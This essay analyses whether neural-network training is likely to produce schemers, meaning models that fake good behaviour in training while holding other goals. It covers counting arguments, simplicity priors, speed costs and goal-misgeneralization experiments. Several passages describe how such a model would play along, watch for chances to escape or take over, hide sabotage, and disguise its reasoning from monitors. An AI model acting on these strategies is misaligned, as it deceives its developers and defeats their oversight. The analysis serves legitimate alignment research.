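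A claim that one solution is flatter than another must specify the parameters, a claim that one has a slightly shorter program must specify the language, and a claim that there are more goals of one kind than another must specify a measure over goals. Even a definite share may be the wrong one for predicting training. If developers train the network with u as its parameter, A's 10% share in the other model can't be used to predict where training will end.

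## The counting argument for deceptive models and its critics

A counting argument is an inference that training will probably produce a solution with some property because more solutions have it than lack it. The argument for schemers, models that fake good behaviour in training, is that a huge variety of goals would give a model a reason to fake, while only a few would lead it to behave well in training without faking. Carlsmith set out this argument in steps and chose not to rely on its strict form, but kept a looser one.

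### The strict argument

Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that could all earn high reward. In the gold-coin example, the training saint wants coins, while the schemer wants something else and collects coins for strategic reasons. A third kind wants something that coincides with collecting coins during training, such as picking up round gold objects. The fourth wants the reward itself. The argument then runs as follows:

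1. Each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

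The first step is open to doubt. A model might want gold coins except on Tuesdays, or in every level of a game except one that never appears in training. There is no limit to the number of such goals, and they all lead the model to collect the same coins in training. Models with these goals would be misaligned, but they wouldn't be schemers. Whether schemer-like goals outnumber them depends on the measure used to count goals.

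The second step depends on scheming being worthwhile, and Carlsmith isn't sure it would be. Performing well in training might not protect a model's goals from change, and the model might never gain enough power to justify the effort.

His main reservation is about the last step, which works if SGD is equally likely to select any individual model that earns high reward. He sees no clear reason to assume this, because the kinds of model differ in ways that could matter to training. He compares it to guessing where Bob will eat. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, choosing a restaurant at random gives ten-to-one odds of Chinese food, but Bob may prefer Mexican. If we know nothing about his tastes, we may be inclined to spread the probability over cuisines instead of restaurants. The number of restaurants still matters a little, because a cuisine with more restaurants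 varies more in quality.

A large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals does not have to be hard to overcome. Factories build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halved the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would cancel the ratio, and Carlsmith's understanding is that training a very large model may take more than a million. This assumes, however, that gradient descent can select against schemer-like goals. If a schemer and a saint give the same outputs and have the same loss, rewarding good outputs removes neither of them. Something else has to favour the saint, such as the schemer's need to do additional reasoning.

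### The hazy argument

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong account of why training would avoid them all. The number of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't determine its probability. A model might also play along in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but that would require one particular goal, so Carlsmith sees no similar reason to worry about it.

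He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and says he would like to break it into parts that people could analyse separately. He also suspects that it may persuade him partly because the people around him already take scheming seriously. His overall estimate of about 25% also draws on other considerations. It applies only to somewhat better-than-human models that have coherent goals, understand their situation, and were trained on varied, long, real-world tasks.

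### A parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (fits the training data but fails on new inputs) can do almost anything on those new inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to select one.

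They put numbers on this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

19,999^(100,000,000), or about 10 to the power 430,100,828.

About 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions fit all 992 training examples perfectly. A function drawn uniformly from these gets each unseen sum right with probability 1/19,999, so it typically scores about 0.005% on them. Belrose and Pope found that the share scoring above 50% was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By a rough calculation, it is 1 in 10 to the power 185 million. Trained networks nevertheless generalise to the test problems.

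The parallel argument also implies that wider networks generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, as long as developers adjust the initial weights and learning rate to the width. The poisoned networks described earlier show that networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain this result.

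The experiment rules out a uniform draw from the functions that fit, as the seven-input task did on a smaller scale. Belrose and Pope conclude more broadly that counting arguments are generally unsound in this area. They apply this to the hazy version too, since there also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit while performing well in training. The broader conclusion doesn't follow from the addition example alone, because a count can give some functions more weight than others.

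### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when we know of nothing that favours one over another. The principle seems right for coins and dice, but they point out that people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails when we divide the same outcomes more finely or more coarsely. If we count each angle at which a die could come to rest, the principle makes every angle equally likely, yet a die almost never ends up balanced on a corner. If we count only whether an event happens or doesn't, the principle gives any event a probability of 50%.

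*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make the same point about goals. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then choose a chord of the circle at random. The chord is longer than a side of the triangle if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. How often this happens depends on how we choose the chord:

| What we choose uniformly | Why the chord is longer | Probability |
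|---|---|---|
| Two points on the circumference | With one point at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| The distance of the midpoint from the centre | The distance must be in the lower half of its range | 1/2 |
| The midpoint, anywhere in the disc | It must fall in a disc with half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method treats some quantity as uniformly distributed, and geometry alone can't show which method is right. For that, we have to know the process that produces the chord. We had the same problem in choosing between w and u as a model's parameter, and we settled it by looking at which one the developers drew at random.

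Carlsmith replied that people can sensibly spread their probability evenly even when no coin or die is involved. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for any given resident seems reasonable. He asked what rule Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference. Belrose answered that a real detective would do better to use whatever evidence there is, such as the residents' ages. She added that when we fall back on equal probabilities, we divide the town by person because we care about convicting or clearing individual people. Goals have no such natural division, so the habit doesn't carry over to them.

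This is a good reason not to derive a high probability of scheming from a count of goals, but it doesn't justify a low probability either. Without the principle of indifference, the count leaves the probability open, and settling it takes evidence about training. Belrose and Pope nevertheless find all the main arguments for scheming seriously lacking and conclude from this that the chance of it emerging spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting those arguments doesn't justify a figure that low without positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they only sketch their reasons for thinking it does.

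### Huemer's restriction

Belrose and Pope report that the philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but avoid its paradoxes by applying it only to the variables that are most basic in explaining the others. If X explains Y, we may treat the values of X as equally likely, but we must work out the probabilities of Y from those of X. For example, a die's resting angle depends on its shape and how it was spinning, so we should not assume that every resting angle is equally likely.

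The most basic random variables in a training run are the initial parameters and the order of the training batches. Developers choose the distributions of both, so nobody needs to be indifferent about them. But we don't know which combinations of initial parameters and batch order lead to schemers, and the restriction doesn't help us find out.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. If a model's goals were more basic than its behaviour, Huemer's view would let us be indifferent about goals without being indifferent about functions. The counting argument for scheming would then no longer parallel the one for overfitting.

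### Goals and behaviour

Some analyses of scheming do describe a model this way, with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in it. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic "goal realism". They defend "goal reductionism", the opposite view, which holds that a model learns many rules of thumb for different situations and that a goal is a convenient way for people to summarise the resulting behaviour.

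One of their objections to the goal slot is that it is inefficient. An engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. Networks trained end to end for one task usually do better than networks built from reusable parts. This makes a clean goal slot unlikely in a model with a single narrow task. The objection is weaker for a model that has to follow thousands of different instructions, because an engine that accepts new goals would be useful to it.

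Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal inside a system may have little to do with what the system does. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the software picks the plan with the lowest estimate. One might say the software's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if N is enormous, the winning plan will be one that the classifier wrongly rates as safe, such as telling staff to clean the room constantly and never operate. The software won't pick a plan to hack the server or blackmail the hospital's administrator, because such plans aren't the best match for the features that marked safe plans in the classifier's training data.

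The hospital example shows only that an internal search can fail to produce coherent pursuit of a goal. The classifier only recognises patterns from past plans and has no model of what would happen if someone hacked its server, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerns models that understand their training and reason about the consequences of their actions. He also points out that explicit goals seem to explain some human behaviour. People usually book a flight to New York because they want to be there and have worked out that the flight will take them.

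The last objection starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same number of flies. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in blaming Fodor's assumption that the frog must have a precise inner target. On their view, evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters.

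But the two frogs do behave differently when someone flicks a black pellet past them. A schemer and a saint likewise behave differently when the schemer has a real opportunity to take power, which may never arise in training. Belrose and Pope accept that a model's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They also say it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. So a goal reductionist can still describe a schemer as a model that behaves as intended until it has such an opportunity. Reductionism removes the special reason for being indifferent about goals, but it doesn't settle how likely training is to produce a schemer.

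### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger, whose 2022 talk contains a similar argument, objected that counting functions was never a sound method. Many programs can compute the same function, so a learner that effectively samples programs will favour functions that many programs compute. He would instead count programs, circuits or parameter settings, using the prior that is closest to deep learning but still simple enough to reason about.

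For example, suppose a model is a string of 100 bits and the training data are points on a straight line. A program that draws the line needs 20 bits and ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ strings compute it. A program that memorises the points needs 60 bits to store them and uses the other 40 to determine its outputs everywhere else. There are then up to 2⁴⁰ memorising functions, about a trillion, and only one line. But only 2⁴⁰ strings memorise the points, so strings that compute the line outnumber them by about a trillion to one.

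A weighted count of this kind predicts that learners generalise, so the overfitting parallel doesn't refute it. It could still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, in a reply to Belrose and Pope, pointed out that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". If whatever random bits come next can serve as the goal, a schemer leaves those bits free. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 20 bits, that any goal will do for a schemer, and that the schemer's reasoning about training takes k additional bits. Schemers are then

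2^(20 − k)

times as common as models with the intended goal. If k is 5, that is about 33,000 times as common, and if k is 25, they are 32 times as rare. Nobody knows either number for a real network.

Another reply in the same discussion questioned whether counting still matters once the items have different weights. A given lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. Defenders answer that multiplying each item by its weight and adding up the results is how one calculates a probability. That is correct, but the argument then depends on the weights rather than on the number of goals.

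Belrose replied to Hubinger that the argument is naturally read as counting functions, grouped by the goal they express. Hubinger's wording in his talk partly supports her. He said that there was essentially only one model with exactly its developers' goals built in, and a huge number that could care about anything at all. When a listener asked what he meant by the space of models, he said that he usually meant either the weights or the functions, and that the relationship between them was close to one-to-one. It isn't, since even the single neuron computed OR with 24 different settings.

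Belrose's other point applies to the version of the argument Hubinger now defends, whatever he meant in 2022. When the count is over parameter settings, "there are more schemers" is an empirical claim that could easily be false, and he has offered no measurement to support it. She also objected to using the Solomonoff distribution as a stand-in, because no physical machine can compute it and gradient descent works quite differently. The Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks would be a more realistic prior, and she challenged him to base a counting argument on it. Hubinger welcomed that kind of argument, but said it was hard to connect such a low-level description to a high-level property like deception.

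Some defenders have suggested counting the quantities that a network computes internally. A capable model probably makes many predictions about the distant future, but it needs only one representation of something that closely tracks its reward. If training turned one of these quantities into a goal more or less at random, it would pick a long-term one more often than one that tracks reward. Researchers could look for such quantities inside a network, but the argument assumes that training chooses goals in this way, which is most of what it has to establish.

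### Whether the lesson carries over

Carlsmith responded differently from Hubinger. He accepted that his hazy reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight before anyone had evidence about large networks, and he thinks that would have been reasonable. If Bob's city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he spent last weekend playing golf, a guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong, but we learn little from that about where he eats.

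The success of neural networks would be evidence against schemers if it came from a bias in training that also works against them. According to Carlsmith, critics have to name a property that training favours and that generalising networks have but schemers lack. Behaving the same way in training and afterwards may not qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. However, its outputs change, and the biases researchers have measured concern outputs rather than goals. Simplicity is another candidate, but some people think it favours schemers.

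Others have replied that networks avoid overfitting because people worked on the problem. Early attempts often went wrong, and engineers kept the methods that generalised. On this view, today's results don't show that expecting overfitting was a mistake, and nobody has yet developed equally well-tested methods against scheming.

The experiments described earlier only partly support this. Architecture matters a great deal, but ordinary networks generalise to some extent even under guess-and-check, so the bias doesn't come only from careful training methods.

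A more important difference is that engineers could detect overfitting by testing a network on examples kept out of training, then discard whatever failed. A schemer would try to pass such tests, so even if methods that prevent scheming are just as easy to find, developers would have more trouble recognising which ones work.

### Selection on behaviour

Counting plays a smaller role in the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025. They start from the behaviour that training reinforces and work out which motivations would produce it. In their model, a motivation gains influence over the deployed system if it leads to actions during training that cause training to keep it.

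Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by one of the model's developers, describes three groups of motivations that do nearly as well as possible by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it such as being deployed. Schemers want influence after training as a means to some other goal. The third group consists of mixtures of narrower drives, such as drives to flatter users and to write code that passes faulty tests, which together produce the selected behaviour. Because all three do about equally well in training, selection doesn't determine which one emerges. That depends on what the follow-up calls "implicit priors", which include any preference for simple motivations and any tendency for unused reasoning to fade.

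A count of schemer-like goals can enter this model only as one such prior, applied after selection. The model also makes the count favor schemers less. Carlsmith lists one kind of reward-seeking model, while Redwood Research distinguishes several. Their goals include high reward for a whole task, high reward for each individual action, and remaining in use even at the cost of reward. The mixtures add many more possibilities, and none of these models has to be a schemer.

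A count is useful here only if it reflects the network's actual prior, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applies this requirement to counting arguments in general. A list of goals simplifies a complicated system and can distort the proportions, much as some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives the example of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Very few of those organisms would have legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

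A commenter answered that training samples from a particular distribution, even if we don't know which, and that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any distribution one could write down. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since it treats the possible distributions as if they were equally likely. The author does take a weaker position than Belrose and Pope, allowing that a count provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers train real systems.

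Mallen clarified in 2026 that the behavioral selection model is also incomplete, because it predicts only which motivations emerge from training. A capable model may later reflect on its goals and change them, and many copies of it may influence one another as people in a culture do. He thinks reflection might be the main cause of an AI system's motivations. If so, even a correct count of the solutions training can reach would describe only the goals a model starts with.

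## Are deceptive solutions simpler?

Proposals for weighting a count of goals usually favour simpler goals. Some people who expect scheming think this strengthens their case, because a schemer's goal can be very simple, while the goal its developers intended may be complicated.

### A world model, a planner and a goal

Hubinger set out this argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He divides a model into a world model, which holds what it knows, an optimisation procedure, which works out how to achieve things, and an objective. The complexity of the whole is then

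complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the objective.

He assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. All successful models then need roughly the same world model and ability to plan, so only their objectives differ in complexity.

A model with the intended goal written into it pays for the full complexity of that goal. A model that Hubinger calls "corrigibly aligned" instead cares about doing whatever some source in the world tells it to, such as a particular person's instructions, and pays only for identifying the source. A schemer pays for the simplest goal that extends far into the future. As developers train for more complicated things, the first two costs rise and the schemer's stays the same. Suppose the simplest long-term goal takes 30 bits. A model trained on a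 game whose aim takes 25 bits is then simpler without scheming, but if the aim takes 500 bits, the schemer is simpler by 470. (These numbers are invented.)

The argument is therefore weakest when the training objective is simple. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, rates the goal of predicting text about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This makes Hubinger more hopeful about the first stage of training a language model, in which it only predicts text. Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next word should be much simpler than getting reward in the current episode. If it isn't, a reward-seeking model could be as simple as the schemer, however complicated the task is. Hubinger thinks reward is harder to specify than it sounds, because it could mean the output of a mathematical function or the value stored in certain transistors.

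### Does a schemer need two goals?

Someone at Hubinger's talk objected that a schemer must be strictly more complex, because it has its own goal and also has to model what the training process rewards. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer description. Its weights need to contain only the world model, the planner and a goal such as collecting gold coins. When the planner runs, it works out that pleasing the developers will get it more coins later, and what would please them. These conclusions exist in the activations, the temporary results of the calculation, and take up no space in the weights. Similarly, a chess program stores the rules and a search method rather than a move for every position.

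This answer also makes the intended goal simpler to specify. One commenter on the talk pointed out that if a schemer can find the intended goal in its world model, a model that actually has that goal can point to the same place instead of encoding the goal again. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that a goal's complexity should be measured for a model that already understands the world. Deception then has an advantage only if a pointer to the intended goal takes many more bits than a very simple long-term goal.

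Hubinger thinks such a pointer could be hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the first thing it sees is a person. A model might likewise learn to obey whoever sits in a particular chair, and training would have to correct every mistake of this kind. A schemer doesn't have this problem, because it immediately uses everything it learns about its developers' wishes.

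The schemer's goal may also take more bits to specify than it seems, since it has to be long-term. The same commenter doubted that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is as easy as Hubinger suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to think it might be. If networks tend to learn robust, high-level concepts, goals stated in those concepts would extend to longer periods. The concept of a gold coin doesn't include when an episode ends, so restricting the goal to the current episode could be what takes extra bits.

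### What "simple" means

Carlsmith complains that discussions of scheming are often vague about what simplicity is, and he distinguishes three meanings.

Hubinger's official measure of simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when written as a program in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language, and the constant that bounds how much program lengths differ between two languages could be larger than the difference between a schemer and a saint. The same problem came up in the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A commenter proposed drawing an AI system's goal as a random bit string, with shorter strings more likely, and the author replied that there is probably no privileged way to encode goals as strings.

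Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of its own parameters the network uses for the algorithm. This avoids translating the algorithm into another language, and training does have to allocate a limited number of parameters. A network that uses fewer of them for its goal has more left for its tasks, so it may get more reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to think that SGD favours simplicity.

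He also mentions the evidence that random parameters favour simple functions, but suspects that the theorem behind it is empty. We can give short names to the most common outcomes of any distribution, so common outcomes would be "simple" by definition. This objection fails because the theorem applies only when the map from parameters to functions is itself simple. Dingle and colleagues' random-matrix map was not simple, so the theorem does not cover it.

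The third meaning of "simpler" is just "more probable". "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because it is more likely to be true. Someone who calls schemers simple because so many goals lead to scheming is using this meaning. That restates the counting argument and doesn't show that any particular schemer is simpler than a saint. Belrose and Pope make the related objection that if we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, we need to know how likely schemers are before we can call them simple.

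Carlsmith doubts that a preference for simplicity would carry over to goals, even if training favours simplicity in a meaningful sense. Preferring simple explanations helps a network predict the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but there is no correct goal that a simple guess would be more likely to match. This removes only one reason to expect simple goals. If the preference comes from the parameter-function map, a network has it whether or not it is useful, so it could still apply to goals.

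### A million parameters or fifty bits

Carlsmith's first estimate concerns the cost of representing a concept such as honesty. Take a model with a trillion parameters, and suppose it uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this kind and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most

10¹² × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10⁶

parameters on average. A schemer whose own goal took a single parameter would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. In fact it wouldn't save even that, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it.

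Carlsmith then considers how much information a network needs to point to a concept it already has. If the network kept its concepts in a numbered list, simplest first, pleasure might be number 15 and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things, number 125,355. The first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. If the intended goal is number 12,634, its address takes 14 bits, while any schemer-like goal among the first hundred takes at most 7. Carlsmith doubts that networks store concepts like this. He sees no obvious reason why a network that already has two concepts should need more parameters to aim at the more complex one.

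To set an upper limit on the savings, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. If the intended goal has an address of about average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. He concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

Fifty bits are a negligible share of a model's capacity, but under a prior that halves with each additional bit, they change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, whatever the model's size. Carlsmith's conclusion holds if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, but not if the network's prior penalises every bit. Mingard and colleagues found a prior that falls off nearly this fast, but they measured the complexity of whole functions with seven inputs. Nobody has shown that goals inside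 a large model follow the same rule.

Carlsmith's 50-bit limit also helps with a question Hubinger left open: how many bits "underwater" developers are, meaning how much extra selection they would need to stop training from favouring schemers. Ten bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, might be manageable with a modest technique such as combining several models, while ten thousand might require a fundamentally different way of training. If the limit is right and the world model already contains the intended goal as a single concept, the goal's simplicity can't put developers 10,000 bits underwater. A goal built from ten concepts could take 500 bits, and one that the world model lacks could take far more.

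### An illustrative balance

The earlier calculation based on Byrnes's reply treated random bits as the schemer's goal. In a fuller calculation, every goal has its own pointer. The numbers are again invented.

Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible schemer goals, about a trillion, and one intended goal. A pointer to any of them takes L bits, and a schemer needs c more bits for its strategic reasoning about training. If each bit halves the prior weight, the model with the intended goal has weight 2^(−L), and all the schemers together have weight 2⁴⁰ × 2^(−L − c). The odds in favour of a schemer are therefore

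2^(40 − c).

| Extra bits for scheming (c) | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | about a trillion to one for a schemer |
| 20 | about a million to one for a schemer |
| 40 | even |
| 60 | about a million to one against a schemer |

Nobody has measured c. The second and last rows differ by 40 bits, enough to store five letters of plain text, and that difference changes the result from almost certainly a schemer to almost certainly not a schemer.

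Each schemer in this example is more complex than the model with the intended goal, but there are a trillion schemers. Hubinger compares only the simplest model of each kind, which he says is usually a good approximation. Here it would be badly wrong, because it would give odds of 2^c to one against a schemer however many goals there were.

More goals can't raise the odds without limit, however. Each goal needs its own pointer, and if the network is to tell where a pointer ends, no pointer can be the beginning of another. For any such set of pointers, the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. All the schemers together therefore weigh at most 2^(−c), and the odds in their favour are at most

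2^(L − c),

where L is now the length of the pointer to the intended goal. This holds even if there are infinitely many schemer goals. With L = 50 and c = 60, the odds are at least a thousand to one against a schemer. If training makes the intended goal so prominent that 10 bits are enough to point to it, schemers are the less likely outcome whenever c is more than 10.

There are reasons to expect c to be small. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects advanced models to learn a detailed world model and to plan towards many different goals, and a schemer could use the same abilities. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes argued that anyone discussing powerful AI already assumes that it can plan and deceive, so the complexity of those abilities shouldn't count against schemers in particular. Carlsmith is less sure, because reasoning about when to misbehave might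 need its own parameters if a model's goals are tangled up with its habits and skills.

Leaving out a term like c can make almost anything look simple. Belrose and Pope parody simplicity arguments by arguing that overfitting networks are simpler than those that generalise, because they can output a constant on everything outside the training set. But such a network also has to memorise the training data, which usually takes far more bits than one rule that covers everything. Belrose and Pope use the parody to reject simplicity arguments altogether, but it better supports measuring the simplicity of the whole model instead of only the part that differs most visibly.

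The comparison also leaves out models that are neither schemers nor saints. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values involve so many rules and exceptions that a rough heuristic could use far fewer effective parameters and still be right on most training inputs. A model with such a heuristic needs no pointer to the intended goal and no strategic reasoning. It fits the data slightly worse, but training can settle on a simpler solution with a higher loss, as it did with the pentagons. A strong preference for simplicity might therefore produce a model that is misaligned but not a schemer.

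### A model that wants hydrogen

If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the order of learning doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with about the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith uses "maximise hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. By this argument, a model would end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen even if its training focused entirely on gold coins and never involved hydrogen.

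He finds this hard to believe, and most stories about schemers instead describe goals that arise from training, such as wanting gold things for all time. Training could make certain concepts easier to use as goals, but it would do the same for the intended goal and reward, which are among the most prominent concepts in training.

Strong selection for simplicity also weakens a schemer's motive for playing along in training, which is partly to protect its goal from change. If the model knows that training will keep replacing its goal with a simpler one anyway, playing along doesn't protect the goal. Hubinger replied that the model could instead reason that it might be the one the inductive biases favour, so it should make sure that it also has a low loss. Carlsmith doubts that this would persuade a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest available.

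### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger concedes that schemers are at a disadvantage in speed. A model that shares its developers' goals can act on them directly, while a schemer first has to work out that good behaviour now will serve its own goal later. If training favours algorithms that need little computation, this extra step counts against schemers.

Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on a preference for speed, because he thinks a strong one makes models worse. His evidence is double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get bigger. In an experiment with language models trained to translate, test loss was highest around the smallest size that fitted the training data. Hubinger treats size as a limit on computation, so he takes the smallest network that fits the data to represent the fastest. But that network also has the fewest parameters,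 so the result counts equally against a preference for few parameters. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data completely.

Carlsmith breaks the schemer's extra reasoning into parts. The schemer has to decide to play along, which he thinks a sophisticated model could do easily. It also has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over, which could be much harder when developers set traps. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly stage fake opportunities. If the schemer also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage, but sabotage is optional.

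He then makes a rough calculation. He assumes that a model can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and that deciding to play along takes ten of them, or 0.1% of its computation. Even by his generous estimate of a million parameters per concept, a simpler goal saves only 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

The two percentages aren't in the same units, though, so a thousandfold difference between them means little unless we know how much each affects performance. The ten steps might barely affect performance if the model can work on its task at the same time. A model with a memory could also decide once to behave well and store that conclusion, but storing it takes space, which makes the model more complex. Training might then keep the stored habit of behaving well and remove the goal that led to it.

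The calculation changes again for models that reason at length in writing. According to a later comment on Hubinger's talk, a few sentences of scheming are a tiny part of an answer that takes thousands of words to work out. In the talk itself, Hubinger thought that rewarding brevity in written reasoning would discourage scheming on easy inputs but not on hard ones. He also thought that training against visibly deceptive reasoning would gain developers perhaps two bits, because a schemer could learn to reason in ways that look innocent.

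Free energy measures fit and simplicity in the same units. A simplicity advantage of 50 bits is about 35 nats, and a difference in loss of 0.000035 nats per example would cancel it over a million examples. If training trades fit against simplicity as the Bayesian posterior does, even a slight drop in performance from a schemer's extra reasoning could outweigh everything it gains from a simpler goal. The difference in loss could instead favour the schemer, because a deceptive model can get a lower loss than an aligned one by exploiting flaws in how developers specified the task, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out.

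Carlsmith also considers whether a deceptive model might perform worse because it does its task only as a means to another goal. If two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other to earn money for paperclips, we might expect the first to do it better. Carlsmith gives this little weight. More generally, he thinks other factors could easily outweigh the effects of both speed and simplicity, since choices such as when to stop training may matter more than a 0.1% difference in computation.

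### Shallow circuits and smooth functions

Belrose and Pope argue that the measured biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. They first point out that deep networks behave like a combination of many shallower ones. Scheming seems to require a chain of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to carry out in a shallow network.

But the chain may be short (Carlsmith guesses ten steps), and a model that writes out its reasoning can spread the steps over many passes through the network. Useful tasks also require chains of reasoning, so a bias strong enough to prevent scheming might also prevent much of what developers want. The claim is more convincing for a schemer that has to do all its scheming within a single pass, where nobody can read it.

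The second claim is that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. This would count against schemers, which have to switch from good behaviour to betrayal when subtle cues indicate that they could succeed. The bias is well supported in both random and trained networks. It should matter most where the training data don't determine the model's behaviour, as here, because no training example shows the model what to do with a real chance to take power. Among the functions that behave well throughout training, the smoothest ones keep behaving well in similar situations.

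A patient schemer doesn't have to react to subtle cues, however. It can behave well until it gets an obvious opportunity, when the input may look very different from anything in training. Useful language models also have to react sharply to small changes in their input, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the right answer. And if a model has a general planner, training doesn't have to add a separate rule for betrayal, because the planner that produced good behaviour during training could produce different behaviour once the situation changes. The smoothness of random networks on images and short bit strings is weak evidence about how likely training is to produce such a planner with the wrong goal.

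Belrose and Pope go further and say that no plausible account of inductive bias supports scheming. They trace the opposite view to speculation about Solomonoff induction. Carlsmith is also sceptical of arguments based on an unlimited search over programs. The argument from pointers doesn't depend on such a search, but it does depend on networks having a prior that penalises extra bits in their goals, and its defenders haven't shown that real networks do.

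They also compare networks with parts of the brain, pointing out that the language areas of the cortex don't pretend to process language while pursuing a hidden aim. But those areas do one fairly narrow job, while the worry about scheming is about systems that understand their own situation and make plans. When asked about whole people, Hubinger said they are partly deceptive towards their brain's own reward system, and cited antidepressants as evidence that people will alter that system when they can.

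## Experiments on which of two fitting solutions training picks

Nobody has measured how many extra bits a schemer would need, so researchers have studied easier cases. They build training data that two known solutions both fit, train networks on it, and test the networks on inputs where the solutions give different outputs.

### One simple cue among complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so a network could get every label right from either half. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled only one half among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling the photographs did not affect its accuracy.

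They saw the same thing in artificial data with 50 features per example, where they could define simplicity exactly. One feature separated the classes with a single cut, and each of the other 49 needed four cuts. The networks used only the single-cut feature. In another version, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels and the others could predict all of them, but the networks still relied on the simple one.

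### Going right instead of getting the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

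Success rates alone can fail to show which solution an agent learned. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points just by avoiding lava and monsters.

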